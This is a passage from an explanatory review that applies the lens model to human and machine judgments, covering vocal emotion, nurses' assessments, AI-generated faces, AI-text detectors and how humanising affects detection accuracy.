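| Anger, German | Computed | .70 | .76 | .83 | 58% |
| Anger, German | Rated | .76 | .86 | .84 | 71% |
| Anger, French | Computed | .50 | .65 | .95 | 37% |
| Anger, French | Rated | .80 | .87 | .95 | 78% |
| Happiness, German | Computed | .24 | .37 | .30 | 4% |
| Happiness, German | Rated | .49 | .69 | .78 | 36% |
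| Happiness, French | Computed | .50 | .51 | .94 | 27% |
| Happiness, French | Rated | .54 | .60 | .98 | 35% |

Each pair of rows covers the same recordings and verdicts. For happiness in the German recordings, listeners and actors appear to have used the voice quite differently when the cues are computed (G = .30), but similarly when the cues are rated (.78). Listeners recognised happiness in the French recordings almost perfectly (r_a = .90), but the computed cues account for only a quarter of that. The implied C is .88, so the listeners must have been hearing something the software did not measure.

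In an audit, computed cues tend to favour the machine. A detector may use the same numbers that the researchers computed, which gives it a high R_M, while a reader who responds to tone or sincerity looks erratic. Rated cues, the usual choice in studies of AI-generated faces, tend to favour people. Entering both kinds of cue in both regressions is fairer, if there are enough items. Rated cues can also be circular, since a listener may call a voice rough because it sounds angry. Bänziger and colleagues had different people rate the cues and judge the emotion, which reduces this problem but does not remove it, since both groups may hear the anger.

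The same concern arises when a language model codes the cues. In *Whose Alignment?*, GPT-5.4-mini coded 45 features of the court cases and was also the judge with the highest cosine with the court (.844). Its own reading of the cases may have shaped the cues in its favour, but Grok 4.1 Fast scored .842 on the same cues, so any advantage was probably small.

Bänziger and colleagues also analysed both kinds of cue together by fitting a *path model*, a chain of regressions. The actor's intended emotion predicts the acoustic features, these predict the rated qualities, and the rated qualities predict the listeners' verdicts. Other paths skip one or both of the middle steps. The direct path from emotion to verdict captures whatever the measured cues miss. With a single layer of cues, this path is the C term in another form, and its coefficient is C √(1 − R_s²) / √(1 − R_e²).

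The acoustic features explained 92% of the variance in rated loudness but only 8% in rated roughness. About a third of the total effect of intended anger on perceived anger passed through the cues, compared with 84% for arousal (how agitated or calm the speaker sounds). Unlike the equation, a path model can separate features that people fail to notice from features that they notice and misuse. But it needs more data, and Bänziger and colleagues considered even their pooled sample of 304 recordings small for so many paths. The researchers also assume the order of the steps, so the model would not reveal whether some listeners inferred the roughness from the anger.

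### Fitting the weights

When cues overlap, few items differ in one cue alone, so the estimated weights become unstable. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* used 20 patient records, five of which appeared twice. The other vital signs predicted 82% of the variance in level of consciousness, which more than doubles the standard error of its weight. The researchers dropped this cue from their regressions, but Yang and Thompson kept it in their later paper, which used simple correlations. Whether nurses seem to neglect a patient's level of consciousness therefore depends partly on the method. G is less sensitive to this problem because overlapping cues can replace one another with little effect on a model's predictions.

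*Whose Alignment?* stabilises the weights with ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so spreads weight across overlapping cues. Suchecki and Florès instead report Shapley shares. They add the attributes to a regression in many random orders and average how much each one raises R². The shares are more stable than weights, but they have no sign, so two judges who use a cue in opposite directions can have the same share for it.

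Suchecki and Florès also checked the shares for GPT-5-mini by withholding the three leading attributes for each question. This removed about half of the variation the attributes had explained. The variation explained by the other 28 attributes rose from .184 to .230, in units of human answer variance, so the model partly replaced the missing cues with others. We therefore can't tell from weights estimated with every cue present how a judge would respond if one were missing.

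Regressions also fit noise. If a judge gives 25 verdicts at random and researchers regress them on four cues, R² will average 4/24, which corresponds to an R of about .4. Cross-validation avoids this by predicting only items left out of the fitting. In Laubrock's audit, R_e is .56 on the fitted messages and .40 when cross-validated. Laubrock keeps each student message and the AI messages derived from it together, so that shared topics cannot inflate the cross-validated result. The problem nearly disappears in the survey study, which had 14,000 respondents and where no R² changed by more than .026.

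Without cross-validation, G can be too low or too high. Noise in the weights usually lowers it. But because both regressions use the same items, an unmeasured cue that influences both the criterion and the verdicts can distort both sets of weights in the same way and raise G. A human G computed on the fitted items is not comparable to a machine G computed on new items.

Yes-or-no verdicts raise another difficulty, because a linear regression can predict values below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression predicts a probability instead, at the cost of two extra terms in the equation. In simpler notation, the nursing study's version was:

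r_a = G p_e p_s + C₁ q_e q_s + C₂ p_e q_s + C₃ q_e p_s

Here p_e is the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities divided by that of the criterion, and q_e is the same ratio for the residuals. p_s and q_s are the corresponding ratios for the judge. C₁ is the usual C, C₂ is the correlation between the predicted criterion and the judge's residuals, and C₃ is the correlation between the criterion's residuals and the predicted verdicts. For written cases, the average r_a was .55, of which the first term contributed about .47 and the C₃ term about .04. The median p_s was .999, so the regression reproduced a typical nurse's verdicts almost perfectly. With so few cases, this is more likely due to overfitting than to nurses judging with mechanical consistency.

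Recording only yes or no also discards information. If a reader's impressions follow a bell curve and researchers record only whether each one is above the middle, correlations with the verdicts fall by about 20%, so an R_H of .80 becomes .64. If the reader says "AI" for only one text in ten, the loss is about 40%. A detector's continuous scores avoid this loss, so the detector will look more consistent than an equally consistent reader. To make the two comparable, researchers can ask readers how confident they are or reduce the detector's scores to yes or no. *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria* compares linear regression, logistic regression and confidence-adjusted judgments on the same data.

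Linear regression may describe people's judgments better than machines'. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which linear models fit human judgments well and more complicated combinations of cues added little. There is no reason to assume the same of a neural network trained on raw text. Researchers can test it by fitting the same cues and verdicts with a more flexible model, such as gradient-boosted trees, which can represent thresholds and combinations of cues. Suchecki and Florès did so and found almost the same gap between people and language models. The R² values for language models were 3.5 and 3.7 times the human R², compared with 3.6 and 3.8 times under linear regression. But their language models received a short list of attributes, and a detector that reads a whole essay has far more opportunity to combine features.

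### One rater or a crowd

Suppose n people use the same weights and their inconsistencies are independent. If each person has a consistency of R, the average of their verdicts has a consistency of R_n, where

R_n² = R² / (R² + (1 − R²)/n)

If 15 people each have an R of .6, the average of their judgments has an R_n of .95. If G is .8, R_e is .7 and C is zero, achievement rises from .34 to .53, although nobody uses the cues differently. If people differ in their weights, averaging can also raise G. In the worked example, H and M each have a G of .62, but their average has a G of .88.

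Bänziger and colleagues combined the judgments of 14 listeners for each German recording and 23 for each French one. Their high values of r_a therefore apply to groups, and a single listener would do worse. It would be unfair to compare a group's combined judgment with one run of a detector.

A similar mismatch occurs when researchers measure agreement. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and a language model judge scored the same work. Human agreement is the average correlation between pairs of raters, while the model's agreement is its correlation with the raters' consensus. The paper calls human agreement the practical ceiling for an automated scorer, but the consensus contains less noise than any one rater. If the raters correlate with one another at .50, a fourth person just like them would correlate with the average of the three at .61. A model that scored .61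 would therefore seem to agree with people better than they agree with one another, even though it did only as well as a typical rater would. Comparing each person and the model with the average of the same two other raters would solve the problem.

Without using a consensus, He et al. replace one human annotator at a time with a language model and test whether agreement within the group stays within a set tolerance. It did for film ratings (p = .004), but they could not establish this for judgments of political statements (p = .155). A high p-value in this test means that the data are insufficient to rule out a difference larger than the tolerance, not that the model differs from people. Passing the test does not show that the model uses the same cues as people.

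Averaging over items also changes what a correlation between human and machine ratings measures. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and automated ratings of 300 samples of text from 25 language models. For guardedness, the ratings correlated at .60 across samples and .78 across the models' averages. The higher correlation shows that people and the automated judges largely agree on which models are guarded, but it is weaker evidence about whether they respond to the same features of a given answer.

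For a lens model analysis, it is safer to fit each person separately and then average the components, as the nursing study did. For a machine, repeated runs on the same input show how noisy its judgments are. When Suchecki and Florès gave GPT-5-mini the same question and description again, run-to-run variation made up 17.5% of the variance in its answers. A linear regression on the attributes leaves 27% of the variance unexplained. More than half of that 27% is therefore inconsistency between runs, and the rest comes from combinations of attributes that the regression misses.

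### Which items, and in what form

Every correlation with a yes-or-no criterion depends on the proportion of items in each category. If AI messages score one standard deviation higher than human messages on some cue, the cue's validity is .45 when half the messages are human, .37 when a fifth are, as in Laubrock's corpus, and .21 when one in twenty is. Judges who see different proportions are therefore not comparable, even if the messages come from the same sources. The nursing study sampled equal numbers of patients who did and did not deteriorate, and *Whose Alignment?* balanced its cases too. Balancing makes the weights easier to estimate, but the judges would see different proportions at work.

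Similar accuracy on two sets of items can also hide differences in the components of performance. Karelaia and Hogarth found such differences between laboratory and field studies, although people did about equally well in both.

The form of the items also matters. In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, 97 nurses judged the 25 scenarios on paper. Five to seven days later they judged the same scenarios with a computerised mannequin. A bedside monitor showed the vital signs, and the mannequin breathed audibly and spoke or moaned according to the simulated level of consciousness. Achievement fell from .55 to .50 and G from .72 to .69, while the measure of consistency hardly changed (.88 and .86).

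The researchers conclude that the nurses were less accurate with the mannequin because they matched the cues to the outcomes less well (a lower G). The evidence for this is weak. The p-value for the fall in G was .033, .051 or .052, depending on the test. On the reported averages, the fall in G accounts for only about .02 of the .05 drop in achievement. The written cases always came first, so boredom could have contributed to the drop, although practice should have helped the nurses the second time.

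The patients were the same in both conditions, so the result reflects how the items were presented, not which items were selected. The regressions used the same vital signs each time, but the nurses read them in a list in one condition and had to pick them up from a screen and a voice in the other. In audits of AI output, people and machines often receive the same items in different formats too. If readers see messages in a chat window and a detector receives them as plain text, the format alone could produce a difference in G.

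## Regression studies of AI-generated faces

People can be worse than chance at telling AI-generated faces from photographs of real ones. A judge who is reliably wrong must be picking up a real difference between them and misreading it. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) used a lens model in *AI Hyperrealism* to identify which differences people misread, then trained a classifier on the same cues.

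### The strongest cue, read backwards

The researchers used 100 AI faces and 100 photographs, all of White people. The AI faces came from StyleGAN2, a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid had assembled the set for an earlier study. They matched each AI face with a photograph of someone of the same gender in a similar pose, and screened out AI faces with obvious flaws.

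Each of 124 judges saw either the male or the female faces, one at a time, and said whether each face was human or AI. They called 65.9% of the AI faces human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones, a result Miller and colleagues call *hyperrealism*. The judges were right 42.6% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

Another 610 people supplied the cues. Each rated the male or the female faces on one of 14 attributes, such as how symmetrical or memorable a face was, and at least 20 people rated each face on each attribute. The raters were not told that some faces were AI-generated, and the researchers excluded 44 people who guessed. This guards against the circularity that rated cues can have.

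The table gives the main results from Miller and colleagues' *Supplemental Materials*. A positive validity means that real faces had more of the attribute. A positive weight means that people were more likely to call a face human if it had more of the attribute, with the other attributes and the true type of face held constant. The last column is the product of the validity and the weight, and it is negative when a cue misled the judges.

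| Cue | Validity | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | −.81 | .58 | −.47 |
| Familiar | −.52 | .21 | −.11 |
| Memorable | .64 | −.15 | −.10 |
| Attractive | −.54 | −.28 | .15 |
| Symmetrical | −.68 | −.22 | .15 |
| Consistent lighting | −.56 | −.12 | .07 |
| Distinctive | .68 | .01 | .00 |
| Image quality | −.60 | −.10 | .06 |
| Smooth skin | −.11 | −.56 | .06 |

Proportion was the most valid cue, and people gave it the most weight, but they took good proportions as a sign of a real person. Together, the three cues people used the wrong way round (proportion, familiarity and memorability) had an effect of −.67. The three they used correctly (attractiveness, symmetry and lighting) had an effect of .37, too small to offset the first three. People ignored distinctiveness, although it was one of the best cues.

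Proportion, symmetry and attractiveness were all associated with AI faces, so their weights need careful interpretation. The negative weight for symmetry applies to faces with equal ratings on everything else, so it does not mean that people called symmetrical faces AI more often overall.

Miller and colleagues explain the validities with *face-space* theory, which holds that people perceive faces by how far they depart from an average face. A generator learns most from the most common features in its training images, so its faces should cluster near the average. Average faces tend to look familiar and attractive and to be hard to remember. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White. In Nightingale and Farid's data, people called White AI faces human more often than real White faces (69.5% and 52.2%), but they called non-White AI and real faces human about equally often (50.5% and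 51.3%).

### The components behind the reversal

Miller and colleagues do not report the matching index, G, but we can estimate it from their coefficients. The 14 attributes explained 62% of the variance in the verdicts, so R_s is about .8. If we multiply each cue's weight in their regression of the verdicts on the attributes alone by the cue's validity, the products add up to −.36. This sum equals G R_e R_s. R_e must be at least .81, because proportion alone correlates that strongly with the type of face. G is therefore about −.5, compared with an average of .81 in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis.

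The correlation between the verdicts and the truth was −.41, so unmodelled agreement contributed only about −.05. This is compatible with the path model's direct effect of −.22 from the type of face to the verdict. The direct effect is the difference in verdicts between real and AI faces that have the same ratings, and the ratings separate the two types so well that few such comparisons are possible. Judges probably misread something the researchers had not measured, but it explains little of their overall failure.

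All these figures describe the combined verdict of about 62 people on each face. Individual verdicts correlated with the truth at about −.15, and one person's R_s would be well below .8.

Asking the judges what information they had used would not have revealed the problem. Only 5.6% of their coded answers concerned proportions or how well the features fitted together, while 10.8% concerned image quality, which had almost no weight in the regression. Some answers also leave unclear which way the judge read a cue, such as "Are they too symmetrical? Are they weirdly not symmetrical?" People who mistook more AI faces for human ones also tended to be more confident (a correlation of .39).

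### What the classifier adds

Miller and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the same 14 average ratings. It correctly classified 94% of the faces left out of its training. It misclassified seven AI faces as human and five human faces as AI.

The classifier used ratings made by people, so people could evidently see the differences it relied on. All 43 raters of proportion gave the AI faces a higher average score than the real ones. The gap was so large that, if the ratings follow a bell curve, calling the better-proportioned faces AI would have been right about nine times in ten. The judges did not know that good proportions were a sign of an AI face.

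The classifier's 94% accuracy is best understood as a measure of how informative the ratings are, and it does not show that machines are better judges of faces. The classifier was fitted to labelled faces, so it weights the cues well by construction, whereas the judges had to guess which way each cue pointed. The classifier also depends on about 300 people rating each face first, because it does not process the images themselves. A detector that works directly from pixels might use none of these 14 attributes.

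### Newer generators and different comparisons

StyleGAN2 dates from 2020, and cue validities can change with the generator. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used faces from Adobe Firefly, a *diffusion model*, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. The 172 participants judged 74% of the real faces and 43% of the AI faces to be real, so there was no hyperrealism. They also rated the AI faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones, the opposite of what Miller and colleagues found. However, they rated each face immediately after judging whether it was real, so that judgment may have influenced the rating.

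Software measurements of face shape give different results. *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) used software to locate 478 points on each of 1,200 faces and calculate how far each face was from the average real face of the same race and gender. StyleGAN2 and Firefly faces were both about half a standard deviation closer to the average than real faces were. Within each source, though, people were no more or less accurate on the more average faces.

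Ivory and Nightingale take this as evidence against the idea that averageness makes AI faces look real. Their interpretation fits the table above, where distinctiveness has a weight of about zero. But people may still respond to qualities that go with averageness, such as familiarity, and measurements of shape don't capture skin or colouring.

How often people mistake AI faces for real ones also depends on the real faces shown with them. In a conference abstract, *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) paired poor-quality webcam photographs with faces that ChatGPT-4o generated in a similar style. The paired faces differed in race and gender in one study and matched in the other. Most people took the AI faces for real in both studies, and this error was more common when the faces matched. The error was not limited to White faces.

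Because the faces were the same in both studies, Gauthier concludes that hyperrealism depends on the comparison, not on fixed properties of the images. This suggests that people changed how they used the cues, but the validities of the cues may have changed too. People who see two faces together can judge by the differences between them, and those differences change with the pairing. When race and gender match, the AI face's more polished look stands out.

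The same generator can also produce the opposite result. In a study by Kim and colleagues, described below, 1,667 adults judged portraits by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, a Google image generator, and were right 85% of the time. The real portraits in that study were not webcam images, which may explain much of the difference. Participants also judged four practice portraits first and learned the answers, which may have helped. Participants in the Firefly study had seen labelled examples too, whereas Gauthier's had no feedback. If people already notice a strong difference and only misjudge its direction, a few labelled examples might correct them. None of these studies varied the examples alone for human judges, so this remains a guess.

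### People who read the cues correctly

Some people are better than others at spotting AI-generated faces without being told the answers. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues (2026) compared 36 *super-recognisers*, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, with 89 motivated controls. The super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the controls 50.7%, according to Dolan's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (2026). The researchers also used neural networks trained to identify faces to measure how close each face was to the centre of face-space. AI faces were closer to the centre than real ones, and super-recognisers, unlike controls, were more likely to call a face AI if it was closer to the centre.

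The controls relied on age instead, and often judged older-looking faces to be real. Perceived age had almost no validity (−.04) in Miller and colleagues' set, which also consisted of 200 White faces matched for gender, posture and expression.

Dolan also describes a simulation in which pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers improved accuracy, while pooling the controls' answers did not. The lens model would predict this, since averaging can improve accuracy only if the cue weights people share have the correct sign.

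Most participants in both of Gauthier's studies were highly sensitive to the differences between real and AI faces, but whether they labeled the faces correctly depended on their general ability to tell similar objects apart. *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces* (Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, 2025) had already linked this ability to success with GAN faces. In the matched pairs, people with more of this ability also learned the correct labels faster, even without feedback.

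UNSW Sydney's press release about the super-recogniser study, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, attributes most people's poor performance to outdated cues, such as distorted teeth and glasses that merge into the face. The study is weak evidence for this because the researchers had removed images with obvious flaws, which made such cues useless in the test, even if they are useful elsewhere. Miller and colleagues defend this kind of screening by arguing that people who use AI faces for fraud also discard the bad ones.

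Flaws, when present, can still help people detect AI-generated faces. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* tested people on faces from StyleGAN3, a later GAN. Without training, super-recognisers caught 41% of the fakes and typical participants caught 31%, according to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*. Five minutes of training in spotting flaws helped both groups about equally, which suggests that the super-recognisers' original advantage came from cues other than these flaws.

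### Vision-language models and young adults

Machines can now beat people at this task without a detector trained for it. In *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language models that accept images. The models judged 198 portraits, made up of 66 photographs and two AI versions of each, one by ChatGPT-4o and one by Imagen 3. Each model first saw four labelled examples, as did the people in the researchers' earlier study.

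Adults in their twenties averaged 88.5%, and those in their sixties averaged 65.9%. None of the 14 models tested in June 2026 did better than the adults in their twenties. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models tested in July, scored 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% with the original examples and averaged 91.9% over five other sets.

| Judge | Photographs called real | AI images called AI | Criterion (c) |
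|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 85.7% | 84.7% | about 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 87.1% | .44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.3% | 100% | −.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.8% | 96.2% | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.5% | 18.2% | 1.45 |

The criterion measures which answer a judge leans towards, and negative values mean a lean towards "AI". When Kim and colleagues say that people remain ahead in "calibration", they mean this balance between the two answers. Claude Fable 5 separated real from AI images better than any human age group, but it called so many real photographs AI that its score with the original examples only about matched that of young adults.

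Calibration can also mean that a judge's confidence matches its accuracy, and the newer models were better calibrated in this sense. Some of the June models were overconfident by more than 20 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But across six runs with different labelled examples, the models changed their answers at least once on about a quarter of the portraits, partly because of ordinary variation between runs. The portraits had been online since August 2025, so some models may have trained on them.

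Kim and colleagues did not measure the features of the portraits, so their data cannot be used to calculate R_e, R_s or G for either people or models. The human participants and 15 of the 19 models were worse at detecting ChatGPT-4o's portraits than Imagen 3's. This result is the closest the study comes to comparing cues, but it is weak evidence that people and models use the same ones, because a better generator may leave fewer cues of every kind.

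### What a cue named in a rationale can show

Each model also gave a one-sentence reason for its verdict, and Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort 3,738 of these rationales into 15 categories of cue. Overly smooth surfaces came up in 49.4% of the rationales and skin texture in 45.4%. Only 10.3% mentioned the eyes, whereas 42.8% of the human participants said they had used the eyes as a cue. About half of the participants also said they had relied on intuition, which almost never came up in the models' rationales.

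When a rationale mentioned smoothness, the verdict was 24.4 points more accurate than usual on AI images and 77.6 points less accurate on photographs. This is mostly because models mention smoothness mainly after answering "AI", which is right for every AI image and wrong for every photograph. A model that chose its reasons at random from a list of common complaints about AI images would produce the same pattern.

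Comparing rationales for the same verdict is more informative. Among the "AI" verdicts, those that cited smoothness were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those that did not. Among the "real" verdicts, the difference for citing skin texture was 25.9 points. A named cue can therefore carry some information about the image beyond the verdict. However, these comparisons pool all 19 models. Claude Opus 4.8 called about two thirds of the photographs AI, so any phrase it used especially often would look like a sign of error, even if the phrase was unrelated to its mistakes.

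People's reports of their own cues have similar limits. Of the nine visual cues on the human participants' checklist, only texture was associated with higher accuracy after adjustment for age, sex and device, by 3.8 points. Ivory and colleagues found that, of eight cues, only reported attention to smooth skin was associated with higher accuracy. Together, these results suggest that skin is a useful cue with newer generators, although it had little validity with StyleGAN2. But people who are good at the task for other reasons may also be more likely to notice skin.

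To estimate how much weight a model gives to smoothness, researchers would need a smoothness rating or measurement for every portrait, like the ratings Miller and colleagues collected. Even then, the model could be responding to something else that varies with smoothness, which is why other researchers change one cue at a time. Kim and colleagues' prompt asked for the answer first and the reason last. A language model writes its response in order, so the written reason could not have influenced the answer, though it might still describe something that did. One model correctly identified an AI portrait but attributed it to StyleGAN2, which had made none of the images.

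## Detecting AI-written text: the reasons people give and the features detectors use

Unlike Miller and colleagues' study of faces, most studies of AI-written text don't measure the cues. They report only how often people and detectors were right, or what reasons people gave. An early exception found that people had similar ideas about what AI writing looks like, but that most of those ideas didn't help them identify it.

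### Shared cues with little validity

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed people short self-descriptions for Airbnb, a dating site and a site for freelancers. Real users had written half of them, and GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models further trained on such profiles, had written the rest. In three experiments with 4,000 people, participants correctly identified whether a person or a model had written a profile between 50% and 52% of the time. Neither bonuses for correct answers nor feedback after each profile improved their accuracy.

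People still agreed with one another slightly more than by chance (a kappa of .07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). To find out what their judgments had in common, Jakesch and colleagues measured about 180 features of the profiles, selected 15, and fitted two logistic regressions. One predicted whether a person suspected that an AI had written the profile, and the other predicted whether an AI had written it. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that more of the feature raised the odds that a person suspected an AI or that an AI had written the profile.

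| Cue | Odds of an AI verdict | Odds of an AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 |

People were right to suspect that repetitive and nonsensical profiles were AI-written. They misread grammatical problems, long words, rare word pairs and contractions. They also took first-person pronouns and talk of family as signs that a human wrote the profile, though neither was clearly related to authorship.

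Jakesch and colleagues do not report G, but their coefficients allow a rough estimate. If the 15 cues were uncorrelated, G would equal the cosine between the two lists of weights (using the logarithms of the odds ratios), which is about .08. The helpful and misleading cues nearly cancelled out, so people performed at chance. With the StyleGAN2 faces, G was about −.5 and people did worse than chance.

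The fit of the regressions implies an R_e of about .3 and an R_s of about .16 for a single verdict. If two people shared only these weights, their agreement would be about .16², or .03. The actual agreement was .07, so people probably shared other habits that the 15 cues do not capture.

Pooling everyone's verdicts in one regression can also hide differences between readers. When Jakesch and colleagues asked for reasons, 7% of the coded answers cited errors as a sign of an AI and 5% cited them as a sign of a human. Opposite uses of the same cue cancel out in a pooled weight, so a cue with a small weight may still matter a great deal to individual readers.

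People's shared habits were weak but could still be exploited. The researchers generated many new profiles and used models of people's verdicts to select the ones most likely to pass as human. People judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the real ones, which is an achievement of about −.14. The selection changed the validities of the cues without any change in how people used them, because the features people took as signs of a human writer were now more common in the AI profiles.

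### Five experienced readers

The five frequent ChatGPT users in the study by Russell and colleagues did far better. They read 300 articles in five sets, and the AI half of each set came from a different source. In the third set, GPT-4o had paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. In the fifth, o1-pro, an early reasoning model, had instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI writing (*humanising*). The five readers, judging by majority vote, missed one of the 150 AI articles and did not label any human-written article as AI.

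The table gives the percentage of AI articles that each judge caught. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors, and the last two are open-source.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five readers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Reader 2 | 97 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 87 |
| Reader 3 | 87 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 0 |
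| Pangram, version for humanised text | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 97 | 100 | 77 | 47 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 | 97 | 57 | 87 | 23 |
| Binoculars | 100 | 93 | 60 | 73 | 7 |

Four of the five readers qualified for the study by classifying at least 90% of the first set correctly, so selection partly explains their high scores on that set. The other four sets are a fair test. The vote also combines the judgments of five people, so it isn't a like-for-like comparison with a single detector. Over all 300 articles, Pangram did better than any one reader.

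The readers explained each verdict in a paragraph, and GPT-4o sorted these explanations by the cues they mentioned. Vocabulary came up in 53.1% of them, usually stock AI words such as "crucial" and "testament". Sentence structure came up in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7%, quotations in 22.3% and clarity in 19.5%. The readers looked for different things. Only one noticed that AI articles kept quoting people with the same names, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Such differences help to explain why the vote did so well. Like H and M in the worked example, readers who rely on different valid cues have a higher G when their judgments are combined than they do individually.

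These percentages are only the weights that people reported. In *It's Giving AI*, Velasquez and Teston (2026) asked 76 readers, many of them writing teachers, to decide who or what had written some research abstracts. They conclude that these judgments begin as a "felt sense" that readers then try to justify. One participant mentioned the language pattern and added, "It's hard to say exactly what tipped me off."

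### What detectors respond to

Some detectors use features that a person could count. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear classifier to 284 such features, including parts of speech, readability and emotional words. On familiar kinds of text, it scored .83 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts human and AI texts equally, compared with .91 for a neural network given the text itself. On new genres and new models, the linear classifier scored .81 and the network .70. Measures of vocabulary variety were the only group of features whose removal consistently hurt performance on unfamiliar families of models.

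Researchers can inspect the weights of such detectors, and these weights differ from one collection of texts to another. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on two standard collections and found that the most influential features differed markedly between them. Discourse markers (words such as "however") were more common in human texts in one collection and in AI texts in the other. One classifier's F1 score fell from 97 to 67 when they moved it from the first collection to the second.

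Other detectors measure how predictable the text is to a language model. The simplest version, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes, averages the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each word after reading the words before it:

score = (1/n) Σ log p(wordᵢ | word₁, …, wordᵢ₋₁)

A high score suggests that an AI wrote the text, because language models tend to write words that language models rate as probable. But text on some subjects is improbable whoever wrote it. Binoculars corrects for this by dividing how improbable the text is under one language model by how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first. Fast-DetectGPT instead checks whether the words are more probable than the alternatives a model would have sampled in their place.

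Pangram and GPTZero are neural networks trained end to end, so nobody chooses their features. Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching AI texts and concentrate the training on cases that are difficult for the network. If the pairs match in topic and length, those cues have no validity in the training data, and the network must learn to use others, which the developers do not need to identify.

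Researchers can still correlate a commercial detector's scores with features they have measured. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, using abstracts of published papers and three AI rewrites of each. Pangram's and GPTZero's scores correlated at .30 to .35 with the share of long words and the share of academic vocabulary. In the lens model, these correlations are cue utilisations, and few others are available for commercial detectors.

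These correlations do not show that the detectors use word length as a cue. If a detector were always right, every cue's utilisation would equal its validity, even for cues the detector never used. Karr and colleagues pooled originals with rewrites, so the correlations may mostly reflect that the rewrites tend to use longer words. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015, so long words alone were clearly not enough to get a text flagged.

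### Recent error rates

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by four language models. With a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1% to 3% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the AI ones. An older open-source detector, trained on GPT-2's output, flagged 95% of the human passages.

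General language models have since caught up with the trained detectors. In the study by Russell and colleagues, GPT-4o caught only 78% of the AI articles and flagged 11% of the human ones, even with a guidebook of the readers' cues. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 4 Carbon a plain prompt with no guidebook. Gemini and the trained detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human texts, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none.

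Rates this low depend on what counts as an AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely flagged admissions essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of the 2013–2015 abstracts, and Pangram flagged 64% of the results. Those flags are correct if the criterion is AI wording, but errors if it is AI authorship of the ideas.

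Unlike most detectors, the models in Desai and colleagues' study also explain their verdicts. Pairs of models mostly cited the same evidence in a text and interpreted it the same way, but they agreed less about which evidence had decided the verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. To test this reason, Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents. At most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts changed on either question (who wrote the prose and who had the ideas), no more than when they reran the same prompt. The dates therefore had almost no effect on the verdicts, even though the model cited them, perhaps because other cues in the same texts were sufficient.

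### Paraphrasing, humanising and new models

Disguising an AI text changes the validity of its cues but not the weights that judges give them. How far a judge's achievement falls depends on how much weight the judge gives to the changed cues. In the worked example, a humaniser that matched the sentence lengths of AI texts to those of human texts would reduce the validity of that cue to zero. H's achievement would fall from .32 to zero because H relied on sentence length, while M's would stay at .32 because M relied on verbs.

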